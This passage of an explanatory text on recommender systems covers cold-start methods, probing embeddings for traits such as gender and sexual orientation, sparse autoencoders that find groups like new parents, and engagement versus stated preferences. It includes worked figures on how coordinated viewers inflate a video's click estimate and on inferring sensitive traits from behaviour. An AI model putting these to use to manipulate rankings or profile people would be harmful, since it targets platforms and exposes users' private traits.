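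PLUM, which generates these codes, is a version of Google's Gemini language model. In live tests, He and colleagues added PLUM's suggestions to YouTube's candidates and, for comparison, added the same number from the best existing retrieval model. With PLUM, click-through rates on the panel of recommendations were 4.96 per cent higher for Shorts and 0.76 per cent higher for longer videos. PLUM also spread its recommendations more widely, with 95 per cent of its impressions covering 13 times as many different Shorts as the existing model's, and 2.6 times as many longer videos.

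Two later tests separate new videos from old ones, which those figures do not. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the video numbers in YouTube's homepage ranking model with Semantic IDs. Overall results did not change, but click-through rates rose by 1.11 per cent for videos up to seven days old and by 0.59 per cent for videos in their first three hours. Engineers at Google made a similar change to the viewing histories in a short-video system. They kept only the first two codes of each video's Semantic ID, which are enough to tell one kind of computer game from another. *Beyond Item IDs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that satisfied views rose by 6.81 per cent for recent uploads, compared with 0.86 per cent overall.

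### Generating the code of an unseen video

Other researchers have found that Semantic IDs hardly help with new items. *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on MicroLens, a dataset of short videos. TIGER, an early model that generates Semantic IDs, ranked the right video in its top ten in 7.2 per cent of cases if the video had appeared in training, and in 0.4 per cent if it had not. A model that generated titles instead scored 4.7 and 1.2 per cent. In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026), TIGER's success rate with unseen beauty products was zero, even for products whose individual codes had all appeared in training.

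The two sets of results concern different uses of the codes, which *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) also distinguishes. A ranking model takes the code as an input and uses it to help score a new video that another part of the system has already found. A generative model has to produce the whole code itself, and it tends to follow sequences it has seen before. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model had 256 options for the first part of the code, about 35 for the second and 1.3 for the third. After one early choice that leads towards a familiar video, the model therefore has almost no way to reach an unfamiliar one.

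YouTube's 2026 successor to PLUM deals with this by blocking the familiar sequences. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) restricted a three-billion-parameter model to about 20 million videos from the previous seven days. At each step, the system allows only codes that can still lead to one of these videos. If the only recent videos whose sequences start with 812 continue with 40 or 61, the model has to choose between those two codes. Using the restricted model as an additional source of candidates for a short-video feed increased views of videos up to seven days old by 5.1 per cent and click-through rates by 0.15 per cent.

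Su and colleagues also tried the restriction on Amazon products, after removing the newest 2 per cent of products from the training data. The model's first suggestion was never the right new product without the restriction, but was right between 1.2 and 4.4 per cent of the time with it, depending on the category. Some improvement was inevitable, because the restriction rules out every older product. But picking at random from the new products was right at most 0.42 per cent of the time, so the codes carried useful information about items that nobody in the training data had bought.

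### Misleading first audiences

All these methods rely on early reactions to predict later ones. Suppose E is actually a dance video, and the platform shows it to viewers 1 and 2, who ignore it. Its repair value is now 0, and its dance value stays at 0 because neither viewer has a dance number to provide evidence. E therefore scores 0 for all six viewers, including the three who might have enjoyed it. A single watch by viewer 4 would have raised its dance value to 0.712.

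A channel's followers can be this kind of unrepresentative audience. According to Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences*, the company used to rank recommended short videos, called reels, mainly by how the account's followers had responded. This favoured accounts with many followers. It also meant a chef's first travel video would depend on the reactions of people who had come for recipes. Instagram now shows a reel to a small audience that it expects to enjoy the video, whether or not they follow the account.

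Whether people click on a new video depends on their habits as well as their tastes. Wang and colleagues found that people who visited the platform only occasionally clicked on the content-based model's suggestions about as often as on the faster model's, while regular visitors clicked on them much less. The same new video could therefore look better or worse depending on which group saw it first.

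When few people have seen a video, chance can make it look better or worse than it is. If 1,000 videos would each get a good click from 5 per cent of viewers, and each is shown to 20 people, about 358 will get no good clicks and about 75 will get three or more, making them appear at least three times as good as they are. The estimate with α and β reduces this error but cannot remove it. Videos that did well by luck are shown to more people, whose responses soon correct the estimate, but those that did badly by luck get fewer chances to recover.

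Coordinated viewers are harder to deal with, because adding more of them strengthens the false signal. If E's uploader persuades viewers 1, 2, 4 and 5 to watch, E gets a value of 0.712 on both factors, and viewers 3 and 6 each get a score of 0.56 for a video that may interest neither. Coordinated viewers can also inflate the click estimate. If 40 friends of the uploader each see an untested video and click on it, its estimate rises from 5 to 52.5 per cent. After another 400 impressions, with genuine viewers clicking only 2 per cent of the time, the estimate is still 10.4 per cent, about twice that of an average new video.

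Such a scheme works only if the friends' reactions count. The platform chooses who sees a video in the reserved place, so a group of friends can't easily arrange to be its first audience. Engineers can also choose signals that are harder to distort. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict how quickly articles and videos go out of date. They used clicks on search results instead of the more plentiful page views, because publishers' promotion had skewed the page views. YouTube says it gives little weight to shares by someone who shares everything, including videos they rate at one or two stars.

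### The belief in fixed audience tiers

Many video creators believe that every upload passes through fixed tiers. In the usual version of this belief, the platform shows a video to a few hundred people, then to a few thousand if enough of them finish it, and otherwise stops recommending it permanently.

Instagram explains in *Helping creators of all sizes break through* that it first shows a reel to a small audience of people who don't follow the account. It then shows the best-performing reels to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on. Instagram doesn't give the size of each audience or the results a reel needs to advance. It describes reels as competing with each other, so a result that takes a reel forward on a quiet day might not be enough on a busy one.

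YouTube's guidance for creators does not mention tiers, but recommenders do use fixed thresholds. The content-based model of Wang and colleagues passes a video to another part of the system at 200 positive reactions, and the video loses its reserved place at a further threshold. Bai and colleagues note that Kuaishou also uses fixed numbers of impressions to decide which videos count as new. But YouTube's thresholds determine which part of the system may suggest a video, not how many people will see it next. After leaving the reserved place, a video competes for each viewer separately and may get anywhere from ten more impressions to ten million.

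The tier theory also assumes a single audience that grows. In the six-viewer example, E can have a high score for viewer 3 and a score of 0 for viewer 6 at the same time. If viewer 4 later finds E through search and watches it, the recommender can start promoting E to a new group of viewers, even if the first group lost interest long ago.

Even so, a video's views may well rise in steps. If the main model takes a day to learn from new reactions, views can level off and then jump when the updated model goes live. Views may also stall after the video leaves the reserved place and before the main system starts recommending it. Both patterns would look like promotion to a higher tier, even though no rule about audience size caused them.

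## What the learned features turn out to represent

Recommenders match videos to viewers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that no engineer labelled. To find out what the numbers represent, researchers compare them with facts about people that the recommender never received, or break them down into parts that a person can name.

### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

The best-known early evidence that ordinary behaviour reveals unstated traits comes from Facebook. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a personality-test app. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of the 55,814 things these people had liked, such as the pages of bands, brands and television programmes. Without using the traits, they compressed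 each row to 100 numbers with the same kind of fit as in the six-viewer example. Then, for each trait, they fitted a simple formula to the numbers of people whose answer they knew and tested it on people they had left out.

| Groups compared | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| African American and white people | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
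| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and heterosexual women | 75% |
| People whose parents had or had not separated before they were 21 | 60% |

These percentages measure how often the formula gives the higher score to the right person when one person is picked at random from each group, so guessing would achieve 50 per cent. They are not the share of people the formula labels correctly. In this sample, 4.3 per cent of the men counted as gay. Suppose a cut-off correctly flags 80 per cent of gay men and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, which is roughly consistent with a figure of 88 per cent. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 others, so only about 15 per cent of the men it flagged would be gay.

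Few of the useful likes had an obvious connection to the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on popular pages that each gave a little information, such as those of Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Even a single like improved the predictions a little, and each further like added less than the one before.

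For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The openness result is better than it looks, because when people took the personality test twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.50. Later results are similar. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that put the correlations for the five main personality traits between 0.29 and 0.40. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43 for income using likes and status updates, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in income between people.

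The people in the 2013 sample had chosen to take a personality test, and the researchers judged ethnic origin from profile pictures. Likes were also public by default, whereas most people watch videos in private. Kosinski and colleagues argued that browsing, searches and purchases would reveal much the same traits. But their study shows only that the information is present in behaviour, and a recommender trained to predict the next watch may or may not retain it.

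### Probing embeddings for gender

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a trait from finished embeddings, leaving the recommender itself unchanged. A common kind multiplies each number in the embedding u by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

probability of the trait = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·u + b))

With an embedding of (1.2, −0.5), weights of (1, −2) and a constant of −0.2, the total is 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 2.0, which gives a probability of 88 per cent. Researchers fit the weights using people whose trait they know, then test the probe on other people. The rule that guessed age from the repair factor was a very small probe. Researchers usually keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might infer a trait by combining scattered traces of it, which would reveal less about how the embeddings are organised.

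Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, probed a neural network that Spotify used to find candidate podcasts. They trained it once with the listener's gender as an input and once without. Their sample contained 9,500 women and 9,500 men, so guessing would be right half the time. The probe identified gender correctly for 99.3 per cent of listeners in the test when gender was an input, and for about 82 or 83 per cent when it was not.

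The podcast embeddings also carried information about listeners' gender. The researchers averaged the embeddings of three podcasts from each listener's history and trained another classifier to predict the listener's gender from the average. The classifier was right 83.2 per cent of the time when the network had received gender as an input, and 82.9 per cent when it had not. A different team at the company could therefore build a model without a gender field and still introduce gender by using these embeddings as inputs.

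Deleting the field did change who was misclassified. The share of women classified as men fell from 17.9 to 11.3 per cent, while the share of men classified as women rose from 15.7 to 23.7 per cent. Deleting the field also weakened the association between sports podcasts and men's embeddings by 22 per cent, and between true crime podcasts and women's embeddings by 19 per cent, but both associations remained strong.

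### Why deleting the gender field is not enough

Suppose women are twice as likely as men to listen to each of three podcasts, and the three choices are otherwise unrelated. A woman is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely as a man to listen to all three. If the service has equal numbers of men and women, someone who listens to all three has an 8 in 9 chance of being a woman. As with the repair factor and age, a probe can predict gender from a feature that training keeps because it helps predict listening.

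Engineers can also try to remove gender from the finished embeddings. One method finds a direction g that separates men's embeddings from women's, scales it to a length of 1, and subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along it:

u′ = u − (u·g)g

If u is (1, 0.5) and g is (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 1.1 and the new embedding is (0.12, −0.16). The new embedding's dot product with g is 0, so a probe that relies on this direction no longer works. However, other directions may still separate the groups. Beattie and colleagues cite earlier research on word embeddings by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that removing a gender direction was a superficial fix because the bias also existed independently of that direction.

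A more thorough approach is to penalise the recommender during training whenever a classifier can recover the trait. YouTube's engineers used a similar idea when they trained their ranking network to discard information about a video's position on the screen. Such a penalty works only against the kinds of classifier used in training, and it can also remove useful information. If more men than women listen to sports podcasts, removing all evidence of gender from a listener's embedding also removes some information about their interest in sport.

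Beattie and colleagues leave open how much of this information a platform should remove. Some people may benefit from recommendations that follow a common pattern, while others may be pushed towards podcasts they would not otherwise have chosen. The podcast example is also unusually clear, because the researchers picked two genres whose audiences they already knew to be skewed. Gender may be harder to recover from the embeddings of a service where men and women behave more alike.

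### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can detect only traits that researchers have thought of and have labels for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a few active features from a large learned set. It learns these features without labels, from patterns that recur across many embeddings, and people or language models name them afterwards.

The individual numbers in an embedding are hard to label because each one usually has to represent several tastes, which researchers call superposition. To separate these tastes, a sparse autoencoder has more features than the embedding has numbers, but uses only a few of them for any one person.

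The network has two parts. The encoder multiplies the embedding by learned weights, adds a constant for each feature and replaces negative results with 0, which gives each feature a strength. The decoder stores a direction for each feature, which is a list as long as the embedding. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to rebuild the embedding. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

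loss = sum of (original number − rebuilt number)² + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The first part rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the use of features, and a larger λ makes the descriptions shorter. Another version keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to 0.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the decoder has learned three directions: repair at (1, 0), dance at (0, 1) and gardening at (0.707, 0.707). A viewer's embedding is (0.788, 0.788). The network could rebuild it exactly with a strength of 0.788 for both repair and dance, or with a strength of 1.114 for gardening alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.158 for the first description and 0.111 for the second, so training favours gardening.

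This answer is correct if the viewer likes gardening. But the viewer in the earlier example who had watched one repair video and one dance video had exactly this embedding. The autoencoder would still label that viewer a gardener, because it produces a short description of the embedding and has no access to the viewing record.

### Behavioural modes in synthetic shoppers

Researchers at Amazon tested whether a sparse autoencoder can recover patterns that are known to be in the data. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, start from the idea that people's behaviour mixes a small number of modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". If a person's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything they bought, it should be approximately

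u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each d is the average embedding of purchases made in one mode, and each w is that mode's share of the person's purchases. Someone whose purchases are 70 per cent "dog lover" and 30 per cent "new parent" should therefore have an embedding close to 0.7 times the first direction plus 0.3 times the second. For averages, this follows from the arithmetic. For a transformer, which doesn't simply average its inputs, it is a hypothesis.

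The researchers had a language model define 75 modes, then created 100,000 synthetic shoppers with two to six modes each. Another language model wrote a purchase history for each shopper, typically about 55 orders long. In each history, 5 to 20 per cent of the orders were unrelated to the shopper's modes. A transformer trained on these histories gave each shopper an embedding of 256 numbers. The sparse autoencoder received only these embeddings and had 300 features.

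It recovered 73 of the 75 modes. A mode counted as recovered if the cosine between its direction and that of at least one feature was 0.7 or more, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. That is a loose match in two dimensions but very unlikely by chance in 256. Two older methods recovered fewer modes. FastICA, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered 59 per cent, and K-means, which groups the embeddings and uses the centre of each group as a feature, recovered 52 per cent.

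Finding a mode's direction is easier than measuring how much of it each person has. The researchers scored how closely the recovered mix of modes matched each shopper's true mix, with 1 being a perfect match. The autoencoder averaged 0.58, FastICA 0.53 and K-means 0.45. The best linear calculation, fitted using the true mixes, reached 0.78, so the embeddings had lost some of the information.

### Finding new parents and film fans

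Nobody knows the true modes in real data, so Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the features could find particular groups of people. One dataset contained 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 Americans, some of whom had reported life events in a survey. The researchers counted each person's purchases by product category in six-month periods, compressed the counts to 128 numbers, and trained an autoencoder with 512 features, of which about 23 were active at a time.

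A language model named each feature by comparing the purchases of ten people who activated it strongly with those of ten who did not activate it. To find new parents, a second language model read all the feature names and picked the relevant ones, and the system ranked people by how strongly they activated those features. The baseline converted the request and the names of each person's purchased categories into text embeddings and ranked people by their similarity to the request.

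The methods were compared by lift, which is a group's share of the top-ranked people divided by its share of everyone surveyed. In the survey, 226 of 4,373 people, or 5.2 per cent, had become parents in 2021. If 60 of the top 226 people in a ranking were new parents, their share would be 26.5 per cent and the lift would be 26.5 ÷ 5.2, or about 5.1. Averaged over new parents and people who had recently moved home, the autoencoder's lift was 5.30, compared with 4.75 for FastICA, 4.29 for K-means and 2.13 for the text baseline.

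The average lift of 5.30 combines two groups with different lifts. People who had moved made up 21.5 per cent of the sample, so even a perfect ranking would give them a lift of only 1 ÷ 0.215 = 4.65. The lift for new parents must therefore have been at least 5.95. If the lift for movers was only 1.5, the lift for new parents would have been 9.1.

The test also used purchases from 2021 onwards, the year of the events, so it shows that the features can detect a new baby from what people buy, which is easier than predicting one. The researchers left out other events, such as divorces and job changes, because too few people reported them or they did not affect which categories people bought from. In a separate test, the researchers used earlier purchases to predict who would later buy from categories such as gardening or pet supplies. The lift was 1.93, against 1.39 for the text baseline.

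Some of the autoencoder's advantage came from the language model that named the features. When the researchers repeated one run with a different language model, its lead over FastICA on life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03.

The other dataset was a smaller version of MovieLens, with a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The researchers trained two transformers on the order in which people had rated films, then searched for groups such as fans of Quentin Tarantino. They counted a person as a fan if that person had rated at least three films from a prepared list.

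| Method | Lift, first transformer (SASRec) | Lift, second transformer (BERT4Rec) | Share of fans with any score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.53 | 2.38 | about 98% |
| K-means | 2.16 | 2.41 | 81–85% |
| Text baseline | 1.64 | 1.64 | 100% |

Neither difference in lift between the autoencoder and K-means was statistically significant. The autoencoder gave a score to more of the fans, and its features overlapped less. When the researchers looked for the five features that best described the audience of the *Jurassic Park* films, K-means returned five versions of mainstream comedy, while the autoencoder returned thriller, action, comedy, sequel and science fiction features. Two quite different methods found patterns that can be named, which supports the view that people's embeddings contain such patterns. The results give less support to the idea that a sparse autoencoder finds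 the one correct set.

The researchers also searched for 14 groups defined by self-reported age, gender or occupation, information that no part of the system had received. The autoencoder's features ranked a member of the group above a non-member in 58 to 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 54 per cent for the text baseline. This is much weaker than the probe's result at Spotify, but the probe learned from thousands of people whose gender was known, while this system chose features by their names alone.

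Some features represented how much people watched. To detect them, the researchers compared the people who activated a feature most strongly with others who had watched about as many films. If the two groups did not differ in the genres or periods they watched, the researchers relabelled the feature as a sign of heavy viewing. Without this check, a language model might have named such a feature something like "fans of Hollywood films", because people who watch a lot have seen many of those.

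Named features also make it easier to search for viewers by sensitive traits. Someone with access to the embeddings and a few example viewing histories could search for recent parents without training a separate classifier. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that the same names could help a company find and exclude sensitive features.

### Missed features and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders have been criticised, mostly by researchers who study language models. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite two critical papers from 2026. In one, Cui and colleagues showed that the method can fail to recover a model's true features. In the other, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed at random values could match fully trained ones. If random directions do as well as learned ones, a convincing name for a feature is poor evidence that the model uses that feature.

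When there are very many random directions for the size of the embedding, one of them can come close to any given direction by chance. With embeddings of 16 numbers, the closest of 300 typically has a cosine of about 0.6, not far from the 0.7 that counted as a recovery. With 128 numbers, the cosine is only about 0.24.

The Amazon team ran this comparison on its synthetic shoppers, using an autoencoder whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. The team compressed the shoppers' averaged purchase embeddings to between 16 and 128 numbers. The nearly random version performed about as well as the trained one only when the embeddings were very short, and did worse as they got longer. This answers the criticism for data with planted modes. The team left the random version out of its tests on real purchases and films because those autoencoders had only four features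 for each number in the embedding. Nearly random features might therefore find new parents or Tarantino fans about as well as trained ones.

The synthetic test also shows that an autoencoder can find a mode and still describe people badly. In the transformer's embeddings, a typical feature's strength had a correlation of only 0.28 with its best-matching mode. One cause is feature splitting, in which training divides a mode among several features that each respond to some of the people who have it. Merging features with similar directions raised the correlation to 0.54, still below FastICA's 0.62.

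If the features leave out something the recommender uses, recommendations made from the rebuilt embeddings should be worse. In Vančura and colleagues' tests on book data, the original model scored 0.489 on a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, but 0.436 after its embeddings were passed through a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder added after training may therefore describe a slightly different model from the one that makes the recommendations. The researchers also trained the recommender itself to use sparse embeddings of the same size, starting with all the factors active and gradually reducing the number each book could use. That version scored 0.491.

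### Features that change recommendations

A feature can reveal a trait perfectly without affecting what anyone sees. Suppose the third number in each viewer's embedding is 1 for people over 60 and −1 for everyone else. A probe would recover this age group without error, whatever the video embeddings contain. If the third number in every video's embedding is 0.2, it adds 0.2 to every score for an older viewer and subtracts 0.2 from every score for a younger one, so the order of the videos stays the same. If that number is instead 0.2 for repair videos and −0.2 for dance videos, it raises the scores of repair videos for older viewers and of dance videos for younger ones.

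To tell the cases apart, researchers have to change only the feature and see whether the recommendations change. Beattie and colleagues did not do this at Spotify. They studied the embeddings used to find candidates and left the final ranked lists to future work, so the 82 or 83 per cent does not measure how much gender affects what Spotify recommends.

Alfasi and colleagues tried changing features in their model of Amazon fashion products, which represented each product by an embedding of 20 numbers. They used a nested sparse autoencoder with 50 features. It is trained to rebuild the embedding as closely as possible from the first five features alone, then from the first ten, and so on, which encourages the early features to be general and the later ones to be specific. A language model labelled each feature based on the 25 products that activated it most strongly.

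The researchers selected six features linked to women's products, such as dresses, lingerie and shoes. They multiplied these features' strengths by 1.5 or 0.5 and recalculated the top 50 recommendations for 50 randomly chosen customers.

| Strength of the six features | Women's products | Men's products | Products in common with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% | 100% |
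| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

One percentage point of a 50-item list is half a product. Each change replaced about one and a half products per customer and, on net, added or removed about one women's product for every two customers. The published shares are rounded to whole percentages, so the true changes could be somewhat larger or smaller.

Several details suggest that the effect is real. The share of women's products rose gradually as the researchers multiplied the features' strengths by between 2 and 16, and it fell when they weakened the features. Weakening them also made bras and lingerie less common, and jeans and athletic wear more common. But the paper gives no margin of error, and 50 customers out of more than a million is a small sample for estimating a one-point change. The researchers also did not try the same changes on six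 randomly chosen features, so we cannot tell how much of the shift was specific to features linked with women's products.

The experiment therefore provides some evidence that these six features influence the ranking, but very little about how strongly gender does, because the features describe products and the data did not record the customers' gender. The small effect does not show that gender hardly matters to the recommendations, because the other 44 features may represent many of the same preferences. In that case, changing these six would have little effect on the list.

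Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, made larger changes to let viewers or editors steer recommendations. They started with ELSA, a recommender that compresses a person's film history to 1,024 numbers, then expands them into a score for every film. They inserted a sparse autoencoder between the two steps. To test the result, they hid some films that people had liked and checked whether the model placed them in its top 20. A version with 32 active features kept 95 per cent of the original model's success on this test.

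To name the features, the researchers passed the films through the network one at a time and compared the features each film activated with the tags people had given it. One feature matched the tags "Hannibal Lecter", "Anthony Hopkins" and "FBI", although the network had received only viewing records. Tags for directors and characters usually had distinctive features, but the tag "boring" did not.

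Steering mixes a chosen feature into the viewer's existing ones. The system first scales the viewer's feature strengths so that they add up to 1, then calculates

new strengths = (1 − α) × old strengths + α × chosen feature

where α sets how strong the change is. For a viewer at 0.6 for musicals and 0.4 for film noir, adding love stories with an α of 0.15 gives 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. In the paper's example, a viewer's usual recommendations were classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Adding the feature for "love story" brought in *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the viewer's existing tastes. Adding the feature for "David Lynch" brought in *Mulholland Drive*.

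Spišák and colleagues tested steering on many viewers. For each viewer, the researchers chose a tag that was unusually common among the films they had hidden, and strengthened the feature that best represented it. With ELSA and an α of 0.1, the recommendations included more films with that tag and remained relevant to the viewer. With MultVAE, another recommender of the same general type, the method failed completely because the same few features best represented many tags. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's. MultVAE's features had nevertheless scored best of all the versions tested on one measure of how selectively features responded to tags.

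## Where inference from shared behaviour goes wrong

A recommender can show viewers videos they do not want even when people can name and adjust some of its features. The label it is trained to predict may count reactions that conflict with what viewers value. The engagement records may reflect the recommender's own earlier choices. Viewers may also watch the same videos because of shared circumstances, such as a storm or a borrowed tablet, which look like shared taste in the records.

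### Engagement, values and stated preferences

Platforms have good commercial reasons for training on engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven platforms, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some people a mostly chronological feed in 2020, they spent about 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months. But time spent does not show whether people saw what they wanted, and two studies of X have tried to measure how far engagement differs from what people want.

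For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and from their Following feed, which contains posts by accounts they follow. A language model scored the values that each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in For You.

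They compared these results with each person's own order of values using a rank correlation. It is 1 when two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n values without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, conformity, and the feed favours them in the order tradition, conformity, caring, nature. Each value's positions in the two orders differ by two places, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the rank correlation is 1 − 96 ÷ 60 = −0.6.

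The posts of followed accounts agreed with people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that For You amplified ran slightly against them, at −0.150. The gap was larger for Democrats, and it did not extend to every kind of engagement:

| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by For You | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
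| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. A Democrat may reply to a post to argue with it, and a model trained on replies will then predict more replies to similar posts. In 2023 X gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a few arguments could outweigh many likes. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing what people replied to or how X weighted replies. Their evidence on replies is also limited, because 149 participants engaged with posts 961 times in total and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

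Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people engage more with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts contradict the claim that this is true in general. The correlation of −0.150 is also weak. In a second study, the researchers found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.037) but again a negative one for Democrats (−0.199), so the result for Democrats is firmer. Since then, X has cut the weight of a reply to ten times that of a like for most posts.

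People's general values only indirectly indicate which posts they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about the posts themselves. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts in each of 806 participants' algorithmic feeds and the ten latest posts from accounts each participant followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one.

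Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but they rated its choices of political posts lower, by 0.18. The posts it chose were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Engagement was therefore a tolerable label for most posts but a poor one for political posts, since people often react to politics they dislike. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, which may have affected the size of these differences.

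Different labels can also conflict for video, although both studies concern a site where much of the content is text. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* reports a live test of a new model for a short-video feed. Skips within three seconds fell by 6.2 per cent, dislikes fell by 8.3 per cent and shares rose by 14.6 per cent, but total viewing time and likes hardly changed.

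Asking people what they want does not settle which label is right, because their answers depend on the question. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt the "ideal" ones were a better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for the service that offered them and to use it again.

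### What surveys and negative feedback achieve

Platforms have responded to these problems by collecting other labels, such as survey answers. Meta trained a small model to predict survey answers about Reels, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, and now modestly promotes or demotes videos based on the small model's predictions. In a test with more than ten million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. These changes are partly to be expected, because the model was trained on the same survey. Total engagement, which the survey does not measure, also rose by 5.2 per cent.

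Survey answers are so rare that behavioural records would outweigh them in ordinary training. On Kuaishou, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5 per cent of video views and few people respond, so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes how the company's engineers gave these answers a separate small set of parameters that training on behavioural records cannot alter. The engineers then trained the main model to score videos that viewers rated satisfying above those rated dissatisfying.

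In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 per cent, and "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent. The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people aren't asked about videos they reject at once.

The gains are small partly because survey answers are hard to predict. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in those answers. Platforms also usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which may understate the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube lost 0.5 per cent of watch time in the first three weeks after it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos,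 but had more than made up the loss after three months. In the opposite experiment, Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Viewers can also object to a video directly, but few do so often. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined about 7,600 people and found that 60 per cent had reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Because direct objections are rare, Kuaishou's engineers treated very brief views as a sign of dislike. According to *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), this raised the rate of positive questionnaire answers by 1.06 per cent but lowered the rate of negative ones by only 0.089 per cent.

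Feedback buttons can work well for people who use them. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts to build up YouTube recommendations on an unwanted topic, then tried to remove them. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. In a survey, 44 per cent of participants did not know the button existed.

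For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues made copies of an automated TikTok account, all with the same viewing history, and had them respond differently to cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16 per cent for copies that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked it "Not interested", which was close to the share for an account with no history. Across 15 further experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not interested" usually worked better than skipping, but five showed no clear difference.

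A more ambitious alternative ranks posts by what people say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set the importance of each basic value and reordered their feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could produce feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds.

Ranking a feed by users' stated preferences may also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts in participants' feeds this way, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, mostly because they showed fewer posts by the other political side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might find more civil posts from the other side.

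### Training on behaviour the recommender helped cause

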